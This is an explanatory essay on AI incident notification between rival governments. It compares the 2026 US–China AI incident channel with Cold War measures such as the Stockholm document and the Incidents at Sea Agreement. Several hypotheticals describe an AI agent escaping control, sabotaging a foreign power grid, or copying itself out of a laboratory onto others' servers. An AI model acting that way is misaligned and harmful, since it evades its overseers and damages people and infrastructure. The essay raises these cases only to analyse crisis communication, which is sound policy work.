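# Shared risk definitions and incident notification as confidence-building measures for AI

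## What confidence-building measures are and how a notification works

A confidence-building measure is a step between rival states, such as sharing information or giving notice, that makes their intentions clearer without limiting what either side may build. Governments developed these measures during the Cold War, at first for armies and nuclear weapons. The United States and China are now planning a channel for rapid warnings about serious AI incidents, as EconoTimes reported in *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). The channel would carry notifications, which are messages from one government to another that an event of a specified kind has happened or is expected.

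Suppose a company in one country runs an AI agent, meaning a model that carries out long tasks on computers with little supervision. The agent gets into the control systems of a rival country's power grid and shuts down part of the grid. Engineers there soon find that foreign software caused the failure, but they cannot tell why. The agent may have malfunctioned, a criminal may have hijacked it, or the other government may have sent it. Ministers have a few hours to choose between asking the other government for help, pursuing criminals and retaliating.

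*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise on a similar case by the research organisation RAND, in which participants played the US president's senior security advisers. The players first faced a massive cyberattack that the government was struggling to attribute. They learned only in the second turn, about a week later in game time, that uncontrolled AI agents were behind it. They preferred incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue AI or someone else. Four role-played discussions are weak evidence of how a real cabinet would behave, but they show that responding is difficult because the right response depends on a fact that the victim lacks and the other government may have.

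### Why rivals misread each other

A state that arms only to protect itself still alarms its neighbours, because they can see its tanks but can't tell why it has them. They arm in turn, and the first state takes this as proof that it was right to worry. Both sides can end up less safe even though neither wanted a fight. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma. A government can't escape it by declaring that it means no harm, since an aggressor would declare the same.

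AI makes motives even harder to judge. Romansky (2025), in *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures Around Artificial Intelligence*, gives several reasons. The same technology serves civilian and military purposes, and private companies lead its development, so governments struggle to tell how advanced a rival's AI is. Developers often cannot explain why a system produced a given output, and an adversary may mistake an erroneous output for a deliberate act. In the power-grid case, this means even an honest government might not know in the first hours what its own country's agent was doing.

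Confidence-building measures address this problem by basing reassurance on conduct that the other side can observe. A state with peaceful plans loses little by promising to announce its large exercises and then doing so. If a state that has made this promise masses troops without announcing it, the other side can treat the broken promise as a warning. The promise is therefore useful even when no notification arrives, provided both sides know which events require one.

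### From Helsinki to Vienna

Confidence-building measures took their familiar form in the *Helsinki Final Act* of 1975, which the United States, Canada, the Soviet Union and most European states adopted at the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe. They wanted to reduce the danger "of misunderstanding or miscalculation of military activities", especially where states lacked clear and timely information. A military exercise can look much like preparation for an invasion, so the participants agreed to announce manoeuvres of more than 25,000 troops at least 21 days ahead. The agreement was voluntary and gave no state the right to check whether others complied.

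A further conference opened in Stockholm in January 1984. Within a week the NATO members had proposed 45 days' notice, lower thresholds and on-site inspection, but disagreement over the conference's purpose dominated its first eighteen months, according to *Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures and Disarmament in Europe*, a US State Department history. The eventual *Document of the Stockholm Conference* (1986) doubled the notice period set at Helsinki and roughly halved the troop threshold for notification. It also allowed any participant that doubted another's compliance to request an inspection, and a dispute over the reasons for the request could not delay it.

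The first Vienna Document, which the same conference adopted in 1990, built on these rules. It added a yearly exchange of data on forces, a communication system, an annual meeting to assess how the measures were working, and a procedure for unusual military activities and incidents. That procedure is the closest precedent here for an AI incident channel, because it deals with unscheduled events. States revised the document in 1992, 1994, 1999 and 2011.

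They did not always revise it fast enough. In 2010 the OSCE, the organisation that grew out of the conference, published an article arguing that the thresholds still reflected the large formations of the Cold War. Although the rules were in force before the August 2008 war between Russia and Georgia, the dangerous deployments that preceded it were too small to require even an invitation to observers.

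In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) make the usual distinction that arms control reduces danger through agreed limits and reductions, while confidence-building measures do so through transparency and cooperation. Cold War Europe had both. Under the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, NATO and the Warsaw Pact accepted ceilings on land-based forces so that neither could launch a surprise attack. The Vienna Document made armies more visible without limiting their size.

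Confidence-building measures are not always clearly distinct from arms control. *Accord at Stockholm*, a contemporary article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, called the 1986 document the first arms control agreement since SALT II, the US–Soviet nuclear treaty of 1979. That description had some basis, because the Stockholm states agreed not to hold exercises of more than 75,000 troops unless they had announced them more than a year ahead. But a state that gave notice in time could still hold the exercise, and the rule did not limit the size of armies.

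### What a notification is not

*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides for a workshop at the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes the three activities in its title by timing and direction. Information sharing is continuous and flows in many directions. Incident reporting typically goes one way, from a company to an authority, within a fixed period after an incident. Incident response happens in real time and consists of containing the damage and recovering from it. People often use the three terms interchangeably. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body for developers of the most capable AI models, warns that confusing them produces mechanisms that suit none of their purposes.

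In the power-grid case, the company that runs the agent tells its own regulator what happened, which is incident reporting. Engineers in both countries cut off the agent's access and restore power, which is incident response. A notification is a message about the incident from one government to the other. It may travel over a hotline, a standing link for use in a crisis, but neither government is obliged to use the hotline just because it exists. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) lists crisis hotlines and incident sharing as separate measures. A shared definition is an agreement made beforehand that a runaway agent in a power grid is the sort of event the two governments will tell each other about.

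None of these replaces another. A company can meet all its reporting duties without the foreign government hearing anything, and a prompt notification does not restore power. The choice of word also has some diplomatic importance. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a preview of research at the think tank IAPS, Elmgren and Koh prefer "notification" because "reporting" sounds regulatory and the channel they propose is voluntary.

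### The six parts of an agreement

Any notification agreement has to settle six matters. The two European texts serve as a worked example.

| Part | What it settles | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The kind of event | Major military manoeuvres | Land exercises, troop transfers and concentrations, amphibious landings, parachute assaults |
| Threshold | How large or severe it must be | More than 25,000 troops | 13,000 troops or 300 battle tanks, in a division or at least two brigades; 3,000 troops for a landing or parachute drop |
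| Deadline | When notice is due | 21 days before, or as early as possible for exercises arranged later | 42 days before; at the start, for exercises without advance notice to the troops |
| Content | What the notice must contain | Purpose, states involved, type and size of forces, area, dates | A set form that adds command level, tanks, artillery, air sorties and the dates of each phase |
| Point of contact | Who sends and receives | Usual diplomatic channels | Diplomatic channels, in writing |
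| Follow-up or review | What happens afterwards | Observers, if the host chooses to invite them | Observers, a right to clarification, inspectors admitted within 36 hours of a request |

Triggers and thresholds are easy to confuse, and it is useful to keep them separate for AI. Two governments might agree that the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, is a trigger. They would still have to decide how capable the stolen model must be before one government has to notify the other. If they set that threshold too low, they would get too many notices about trivial incidents. The 2008 deployments are an example of a threshold set too high.

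Notification deadlines work differently for unplanned events. Stockholm notices mostly came weeks in advance, whereas an AI notice would come hours or days after something had gone wrong. The closest precedent in the table is an exercise held without warning to the troops involved, where the state gave notice as the exercise began. The NIST slides caution against reporting deadlines too short for thorough analysis. Governments face a similar problem, because an early notice will contain little and may contain errors, while a complete one may arrive after the other side has acted. An agreement can ease this problem by asking for a bare warning at once and corrections later, which makes follow-up an important part of the notification.

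In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) divide incident reporting by companies into seven dimensions: policy goal, who submits and receives reports, type of incident, level of risk materialisation, enforcement, anonymity of reporters, and what happens after a report. Several of these match the six parts above. "Level of risk materialisation", for instance, covers whether near misses count, which are events that could have caused serious harm but did not. Anonymity is important for an employee who exposes an employer but hardly matters for a foreign ministry. Deadline and content are not among the seven dimensions, but they need separate treatment between rival governments because a late or vague message can itself cause harm.

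### The steps a notice must survive

An army knows about its exercises in advance, so its government only has to fill in the form and send it. An AI incident isn't known in advance, and giving notice of one takes five steps, any of which can fail.

The first step is *detection*, usually by a company rather than a government. RAND's players expected that the US government would depend on the owners and operators of affected networks for information about the AI's behaviour. Developers may also have limited information. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that a developer may see its model give dangerous help, or discover that its weights have left its systems, without seeing the harm that follows elsewhere.

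*Recognition* means seeing that the agreement covers this kind of event. An engineer who only logs "unusual outbound traffic" has detected the power-grid incident but not recognised it. The next step is *passage upward at home*, in which the report goes from the engineer through managers and lawyers to a regulator, and then to the office that deals with the other country. People at each stage have reasons to wait for more certainty, or for someone else to take the blame. Elmgren and Koh regard weak domestic reporting as an international problem because poor visibility on either side could itself cause confusion or misperception.

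The next step is *transmission*, which requires a working link and a counterpart willing to answer. The last is *correct reading by the receiver*, who must both understand the message and believe it. Elmgren and Koh note that existing US–China channels lack the specialised expertise to judge what an AI incident signifies, and they suggest pairing diplomats with technical agencies. It is harder to ensure that the receiver believes the message, since "We have lost control of a model" might be the truth or a cover story. Stockholm inspectors could count tanks, but Fujimoto and Benz observe that AI has no equivalent of the physical measurements that nuclear verification relies on.

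A notification works only if all five steps succeed. If each step worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would work about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). To get a correct reading 90% of the time, each step would have to work about 98% of the time. These numbers are only illustrative, and real failures would not be independent, since a government bent on concealment can block several steps at once. Still, a fast and secure line might disappoint because it addresses only transmission, the one of the five steps that two governments can most easily build together.

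### Why definitions come first

Recognition is the step that depends most directly on shared definitions. Gomez and colleagues, who tried a set of alert criteria on ten AI incidents, write that triggers depend on both definitions and data about what is happening, so a gap in either affects the triggers. If nobody has defined a category of harm, nobody can score its severity, and no threshold can be crossed.

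An undefined term in a notification agreement can leave rivals more suspicious of each other than they would be with no agreement. Suppose two governments promise to notify each other of any "loss of control". One takes this to mean an AI system that its developer can no longer direct or stop, while the other counts only systems that have already caused deaths. An AI agent then escapes in the second country, hurts nobody there, and spreads abroad. Officials in the second country stay silent in good faith, because the escape doesn't meet their definition. Officials in the first conclude that the second country is hiding something, though they would have read little into the silence if there had been no agreement.

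In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing dialogue with four functions, putting shared definitions first and notification procedures third. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* similarly argues that regulators need shared reference points to work across borders.

Talks may never get past the definitions. Romansky sees this in international deliberations on military AI, where delegates discuss definitions "to little or no avail". Elmgren and Koh would start work on a channel before domestic reporting systems mature, because the technology will keep advancing in the meantime. The European precedent offers a partial solution. The Stockholm negotiators counted troops and tanks, so they did not need a theory of what makes an exercise threatening. Agreeing on a short list of events that both sides would recognise is a far smaller task than defining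 AI risk in general, though AI has no unit as easy to count as a battle tank.

Agreeing on even a short list of events can build some confidence before anyone sends a notice. Each delegation has to reveal what it fears when it argues over which events belong on the list, but it doesn't have to disclose what it has built. Romansky argues that such talks are valuable as a process because they open diplomatic channels and keep them open. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, a Tech Policy Press article written ahead of the 2026 summit, reports that unofficial talks between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University, which began in 2019, helped lay the groundwork for a US–China government meeting on military AI in Geneva in May 2024. It adds that the governments had not resumed their own dialogue since, although the unofficial talks had continued.

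## The United States–China AI incident channel of 2026

The United States and China resumed official talks on AI in 2026, and in late September they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. Each government has published only a few sentences about it. Most other details come from remarks by Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, who negotiated for the American side.

### From Geneva to Beijing

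US and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The previous November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed on the need for the talks at a summit in Woodside, California. Each side was to explain its view of the risks of advanced AI systems and what it was doing about them, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024). The American officials came from the White House and the departments of State and Commerce. The White House afterwards listed six Chinese bodies as participants, including the foreign ministry, the science and industry ministries, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

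According to Brookings's *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the meeting went badly because Washington sent technical experts while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials, so the discussion drifted from AI risks to politics and trade. Several of the Chinese bodies on the official list deal with technology, which complicates this account a little, but the list does not show how expert their delegates were. An incident channel could suffer from the same mismatch.

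*Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Sandia National Laboratories, 2025) judged the results of the talks modest. The best-known result of this period was Biden and Xi's affirmation, in Lima on 16 November 2024, that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement does not call for either government to notify the other when an AI system fails.

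Official talks then lapsed until Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, the state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported. Geopolitechs noted in *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* that the White House had made no formal announcement, although Trump and Bessent had more or less confirmed the dialogue in public remarks.

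Expectations for the first round were low. In July the consultant Paul Triolo told Reuters that the two sides would probably try to agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier AI model (one of the most capable in existence). His comment appears in the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. The governments' September announcements cover the channel but do not define a frontier model.

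### Six days in September

On 20 September Bessent met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. "We want a shared vision of common goals and common threats," he told reporters, according to ABC News' *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (2026). Chinese state media reported only that the two men had discussed AI issues. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, added that the proposal left out US export controls on AI chips and that Beijing had not yet answered.

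Xi arrived in Washington on Wednesday 23 September for a three-day state visit. On Thursday Trump wrote on social media that AI would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is", as The News International reported in *Trump says Superintelligence will be a 'big topic' with Xi* (2026). At the White House that morning, Xi proposed that the two countries continue their AI dialogue and work together against misuse of the technology, and Trump agreed that they should keep talking.

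Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) observed in *Before the first AI crisis* on 25 September that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. Late that night, the White House published a fact sheet that included the channel. Berkowitz (2026) reported it the next morning in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. China released its own statement on 26 September.

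### Two announcements and two names

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the state visit is mostly about trade, with a short passage on AI. The Korea Times's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quoted that passage word for word. Xinhua's *Urgent: China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gave the Chinese wording.

| Point | White House | Chinese statement, as Xinhua reported it |
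|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence" (SI) | Artificial intelligence (AI) |
| Dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two countries "agreed to establish" it |
| Purpose of the dialogue | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November |
| Channel | Agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agreed to establish one for "AI-related incidents" |
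| Definition of an incident | None | None |

The two governments' accounts agree on substance, which has some value because governments sometimes give incompatible accounts of a summit. Both confirmed a dialogue, a date for the next round and a channel. Both said they had agreed to establish the channel, so neither announced in September that it was working.

China's one-page readout gave few details, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). It included a plan to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between the two militaries, a separate arrangement from the AI channel. An accident with a military AI system could plausibly fall under either arrangement, and the published texts do not specify which one officials should use.

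The names differ because Trump dislikes the word "artificial", which he thinks makes the intelligence sound fake. The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead, but Xinhua's report omitted this and used "AI". China's foreign ministry said it "respects" Trump's choice of term and "attaches importance" to it (CNA, *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI*, 2026). On 29 September, Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "artificial intelligence", according to another White House *Fact Sheet* (2026).

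This may be harmless, since "SI" is now the new name for AI in American documents. But researchers have long used "superintelligence" to mean a system far more capable than any human. An official who read "SI incident" in that older sense could decide that a runaway agent in a power grid did not qualify because it was not superintelligent. "AI-related incident" could be read too broadly, to include a faulty chatbot. A one-sentence definition would rule out both readings.

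### What happened in November

Bessent gave the fullest public account of the plan on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York. He described the dialogue as a way to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026). He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, and described the channel as a direct way for them to alert each other to serious incidents. He said the coming leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue.

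Trump and Xi met there for about an hour on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) has one sentence on AI, which reports that Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control. Trump told NBC that the leaders had agreed it would be good to have at least minimal safeguards but had not discussed what that meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

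The next day Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. Xinhua had not mentioned this agreement. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, reported his remarks. If both governments hold to the agreement, it goes well beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. For now it rests on Bessent's description, and Xi's own words about human control were general and did not refer to the military. On 28 November Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

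Neither Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting nor the Reuters report of Bessent's remarks mentions the incident channel or a separate session of the dialogue. The Korea Times had taken the exchange due "by November" to be the leaders' meeting itself. If that reading is right, the November round took up only part of an hour between the two presidents, which was not a suitable setting for drafting a list of triggers.

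Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Reuters expects tariff cuts and the trade truce, which expires on 10 January 2027, to come up there (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than contentious matters such as AI and chip controls, and that both sides might prefer an easy start. The incident channel should be one of the less contentious AI matters, but it still has to compete with farm trade for time.

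### What each side wants

A notification channel may be close to the most that Trump would accept. He has resisted calls to slow AI development, arguing that this would help China catch up. A promise to give notice doesn't slow development, so it is compatible with leaving AI "exactly where it is". In Shenzhen he again rejected strong AI regulation, the same day he spoke in favour of minimal safeguards.

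Soon after the September summit, President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that the United States was committed to dialogue, but that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, quotes him and adds that Washington has also asked the G20 not to govern AI. Bessent made a more practical argument in September. He compared AI to other cross-border activity in which the two leading powers benefit from being more transparent with each other. This is the usual argument for a confidence-building measure, and it does not require trusting China's aims.

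Beijing places the channel within a larger project. At the White House, Xi said that the two countries should each play to their strengths instead of guarding against each other, according to Sputnik's Chinese-language report *白宫：中美两国元首同意将相关新兴技术称为“超级智能”，而非“人工智能”* (2026). The remark sounds like a complaint about chip controls. On 28 September a journalist suggested to Guo that the new mechanism looked more like the American approach, with its narrow focus on safety and warnings, than China's preference for broad multilateral rules. Guo neither accepted nor rejected the comparison, but said that the United Nations should remain the main channel for governing AI and that China was also willing to talk to the United States, as Sputnik reported in *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026).

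Some Chinese scholars share the American preference for a narrow approach. One from Tsinghua University, cited in *China US launch AI dialogue*, calls a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and would start where the two countries' interests clearly overlap, for example with a dialogue on terminology, joint or parallel exercises, and communication about incidents. She also warns that one side could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack, a danger on which there is some agreement even between people who disagree about who should govern AI.

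Chip controls are the harder dispute, and people disagree about whether the AI talks should cover them. Bessent kept them out of his September proposal, while Brookings lists them among the issues the dialogue needs to address. Events in November support keeping them apart. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, and the leaders still met and talked about AI. If the channel had depended on a settlement over chips, it might already have failed.

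A drawback of this separation is that a government that thinks its rival is trying to hold it back may suspect that questions about an incident are an attempt to learn what it has built. Bessent gave Beijing some reason for that suspicion on 20 November, when he described America's technological lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. He may well be right that people are using Chinese models in cyberattacks, but Chinese officials will still have to decide how candid to be with someone who describes their models that way.

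### How much of the agreement is public

The public record contains little about the six parts of a notification agreement, and a disproportionate share of it comes from Bessent. China has confirmed that there will be a channel for AI-related incidents, but the words "serious", "prompt" and "national security" are his.

The *trigger* for a notification has been named but not defined. Bessent spoke in September of incidents that could affect national security. By November he wanted each government to be able to warn the other promptly when its models were involved in a serious incident, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The phrase "its models" is ambiguous. Suppose a Chinese company publishes a model's weights, and criminals in a third country download the model and use it against American hospitals. The model is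 Chinese, but the company has no control over that copy, and Beijing may know less about the attack than Washington does. Brookings also lists open models among the questions the dialogue has to settle.

The only *threshold* is the word "serious", with nothing like Stockholm's counts of troops and tanks. A blackout caused by a foreign agent would count as serious on any reading, so the missing number matters more for cases such as a model that copies itself out of a laboratory, runs on someone else's servers for an afternoon and harms nobody. One government might regard that as the most important warning it could receive, while the other might see a routine security problem that its own company had already fixed.

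"Prompt" is likewise the only public indication of a *deadline*, and it does not specify when the notification period starts. A ministry could pass on a warning within an hour of hearing about an incident and still be ten days late if the company had spent ten days investigating before reporting it. On *content*, Berkowitz found it unclear what kinds of notifications the two sides would give each other. A bare statement that a model is out of control might be enough to stop a minister from retaliating, but engineers who want to block the model would need to know how to recognise it, and its developer may not want a rival to have that information.

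The governments have also not named a point of contact. EconoTimes reported on 17 November that public statements did not identify who would staff the channel. The US Treasury negotiated with a Chinese vice premier, but it was not among the three bodies that the White House listed for its Geneva delegation. The Treasury will not necessarily staff the channel, but whoever does will need the expertise to understand a warning and the authority to pass it on at once. Berkowitz notes that some people have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". That comparison offers limited reassurance, because calls on existing telephone links between American and Chinese military officials have gone unanswered.

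*Follow-up* has the most material to build on. The dialogue could review past alerts and improve the criteria, much as the annual meetings did under the Vienna Document, and Bessent's planned exchange on testing would give experts on both sides a reason to get to know each other before a crisis. But neither September announcement connects the dialogue to the channel in this way, and EconoTimes found no public account of what happens after an alert. If Washington learns from a security company that a Chinese model escaped a month ago, or Beijing learns the same about an American one, it also has no published procedure for asking why it wasn't told.

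## Naval and nuclear notifications between Washington and Moscow

Between 1963 and 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union made five arrangements covering warships and nuclear missiles. In them, they worked out most of the details that Washington and Beijing have yet to publish for AI.

| Arrangement | Trigger | Deadline | Channel | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | None | None | Direct link between the two leaders | None |
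| Accident Measures Agreement, 1971 | Unexplained nuclear incidents; unidentified objects on warning systems; interference with those systems; missile launches towards the other country | Immediately; in advance for launches | Hotline for urgent messages, any channel for others | Consultations when both agree |
| Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | Planned actions that endanger ships or aircraft; incidents between the two forces | Three to five days ahead, as a rule, for planned actions | Notices to mariners and airmen; naval attachés for incidents | Annual review |
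| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, 1987 | None of their own: they carry notices due under other agreements | Set by those agreements | A dedicated link between two offices | Annual meeting on how the link is working |
| Missile launch notification agreement, 1988 | Any launch of a long-range ballistic missile from land or a submarine | At least 24 hours ahead | The risk reduction centres | Consultations when both agree |

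### The hotline and the accident agreement

Washington and Moscow set up the hotline in the year after the Cuban missile crisis. The 1971 accident agreement specified certain messages to be sent over it. The agreement came out of the talks on limiting strategic weapons, where early discussions showed that both delegations worried about accidental war, according to the U.S. State Department's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War*.

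Each government must notify the other immediately of an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation. It must do the same if its missile warning systems detect unidentified objects, or if something seems to be interfering with those systems. These duties apply only when the event could create a risk of nuclear war. In practice, the government that would have to send the notice judges this risk, so the threshold is nearly as open as the word "serious" in the AI channel. Unlike the published AI plans, the agreement also lets either government ask the other for information after other unexplained nuclear incidents, though it does not require an answer.

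A false alarm in 1983 suggests how hard it would be to notify the other side of a doubtful warning. On 26 September, the Soviet early warning system mistakenly detected five missile launches from the United States, and one colonel, Stanislav Petrov, decided not to escalate the alert (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023, *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*). An officer who believed the system would have seen American missiles rather than the unidentified objects covered by the duty to notify, while one who disbelieved it would have seen a faulty system and little risk of war. The duty fits best when the officer is unsure, but then there are only minutes to get a message to Moscow and on to Washington. An AI company that suspects, but can't yet show, that a model has copied itself out of its systems would face the same kind of doubt, though usually with more time.

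### Rules for ships that meet

By the late 1960s, U.S. and Soviet naval ships and aircraft were bumping, buzzing and threatening each other at sea. Soviet warships collided with the destroyer USS Walker in the Sea of Japan. In April 1968, after a series of incidents there, the United States proposed talks. On 25 May, a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea while making close passes by the USS Essex, killing its whole crew (Pedrozo, 2012, *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*).

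Moscow did not accept the invitation until November 1970, but naval staffs needed only two sessions of nine days each to reach an agreement. Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, attributes this speed to practical discussion away from political attention. The US Navy secretary, John Warner, and the Soviet navy's commander, Sergei Gorshkov, signed the agreement in Moscow four years to the day after the bomber crash.

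Most of the agreement sets rules for captains and pilots on and over the high seas. Ships must stay well clear of each other and must not hinder the manoeuvres of the other side's formations. Formations must not manoeuvre in busy shipping lanes with traffic separation schemes. Ships may not stage mock attacks, fire objects towards passing ships or shine lights onto their bridges, and pilots may not perform aerobatics over ships. A 1973 protocol extended the ban on mock attacks to cover merchant ships. The rules apply to submarines only when they are on the surface.

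Neither navy had to stop spying on the other. A ship on surveillance duty only had to keep "a distance which avoids the risk of collision", as quoted in *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro Atlantic Area Annex* (Raynova, 2016). Unlike the Stockholm rules, which used troop and tank counts, this rule gave no number, so captains had to use their own judgement and the navies had to argue about the hard cases afterwards.

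Captains also had to signal what they were about to do. The international code that merchant ships use did not cover everything warships do near each other, so in 1974 the two sides adopted a supplementary table of signals. The U.S. Navy's *United States/Russian Federation Incidents at Sea and Dangerous Military Activities Agreements* (2008), an instruction to its officers, explains how to use the table. A ship first sends "YV1" to show that the next signal comes from the supplementary table. It might then send "UY1-120", which means it is preparing to launch or recover aircraft on a course of 120 degrees. The other ship replies "ZL1" if it understood the signal, or "ZL3" if it received the signal but did not understand it. Crews can also send "ZF1" to propose a practice session.

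The closest signal to an AI incident notice is the three-character "PJ3", which means "Caution, I have a steering casualty." A warship that swerves because its rudder has jammed looks much like one that is trying to ram. The signal lets the captain tell the other side that the movement is a malfunction without disclosing what broke or why. The other captain still has to decide whether to believe it, but can also watch what the ship does next.

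According to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, the agreement generally calls for three to five days' notice of planned activities that could endanger ships or aircraft. These warnings go to all mariners and airmen. They announce an area to avoid but don't have to identify the danger, so a reader might not know whether to expect gunnery practice or a missile test.

### The annual review

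The US Navy reports incidents in two stages. The ship or aircraft involved first sends a prompt message, without waiting to collect documents, so that officers in Washington can discuss the incident with the Russian naval attaché shortly after it happens. The Navy instructs them not to call these exchanges diplomatic protests. A detailed report follows within 15 working days, with a chronology, a reconstruction on charts and preferably video. Units must report alleged American violations as well as Russian ones. The two navies review the evidence at an annual meeting, which they take turns hosting.

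The first review took place in Washington in May 1973. *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016) describes how Vice Admiral J.P. Weinel prepared the American delegation by telling them to "take no interest whatsoever in any kinds of secrets" and to admit to themselves that the Russians could be right. The Soviet delegation's luggage had missed a connecting flight. When Admiral Vladimir Alekseyev demanded to know where it was, Weinel falsely replied that the Americans had not finished searching it. Alekseyev took this for candour and spent the rest of the visit praising Weinel's honesty. The meeting produced the protocol on merchant ships.

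The review faced a harder test in 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The US Navy had sent the landing ship USS Harlan County to observe a Soviet exercise in the Barents Sea, and accused Soviet ships and aircraft of six violations in eight days. Two more incidents followed that month. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the review, which was due in Moscow on 12 May. A legal adviser, M.J. Cifrino, argued that the Soviets might claim a postponement breached the agreement, and that the review was the proper place to seek redress for violations. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) recounts that the delegation went but declined the lavish outings of earlier years. Soviet officers repeatedly told the Americans that the Soviet navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

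These meetings were low-key but not secret. Three weeks after the 1983 review, Navy Secretary John Lehman told a news conference that when the Americans raised a pattern of Soviet harassment at the annual meeting, the harassment stopped. He added that, after Soviet complaints, the US Navy had changed how its planes approached Soviet bombers. Lehman spoke for one of the parties, but his account includes a concession by his own side, which makes it more believable than a simple claim of success.

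In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, and the Soviet navy then interfered with American and Japanese recovery work. The United States protested under the Incidents at Sea Agreement. The commander of the US Pacific Fleet summed up the message as "If the Incidents at Sea Agreement means anything, cut it out," and said the Soviets then stopped. American delegates found their Soviet counterparts conciliatory at the next review of the agreement.

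### Whether incidents became rarer

Accounts differ on whether incidents became less frequent after the agreement. Pedrozo, citing a 2009 article by Eric McVadon, a retired admiral, writes that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 two years after the agreement took effect. Lehman said in 1985 that they were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s. But the EastWest Institute's *What Two Russian Jets Can Teach Us about the South China Sea* reports that the two navies had about as many serious incidents in the twenty years after 1972 as in the twenty years before.

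All of these could be true. A fall in minor harassment can bring the total down while the number of serious incidents stays level, and a good result after two years may not last for twenty. The amount of contact also changed. A book review from the US Air Force's Air University says American naval dominance went unchallenged in the 1950s because Soviet strategists thought nuclear weapons had made navies irrelevant. For many of the twenty years before 1972, then, American ships had few Soviet warships to meet. If the larger Soviet fleet of the 1970s and 1980s met American ships far more often, a steady number of serious incidents would mean that each encounter had become safer. Testing this would require a count of encounters as well as incidents.

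The EastWest Institute draws a different conclusion, which is more relevant to notification. In its view, both countries were likely to keep behaving dangerously when they saw a political advantage in it, but each could be more confident that the other wasn't trying to start a war. On this reading, a confidence-building measure can succeed by changing how each side interprets incidents, even if the number of incidents doesn't fall.

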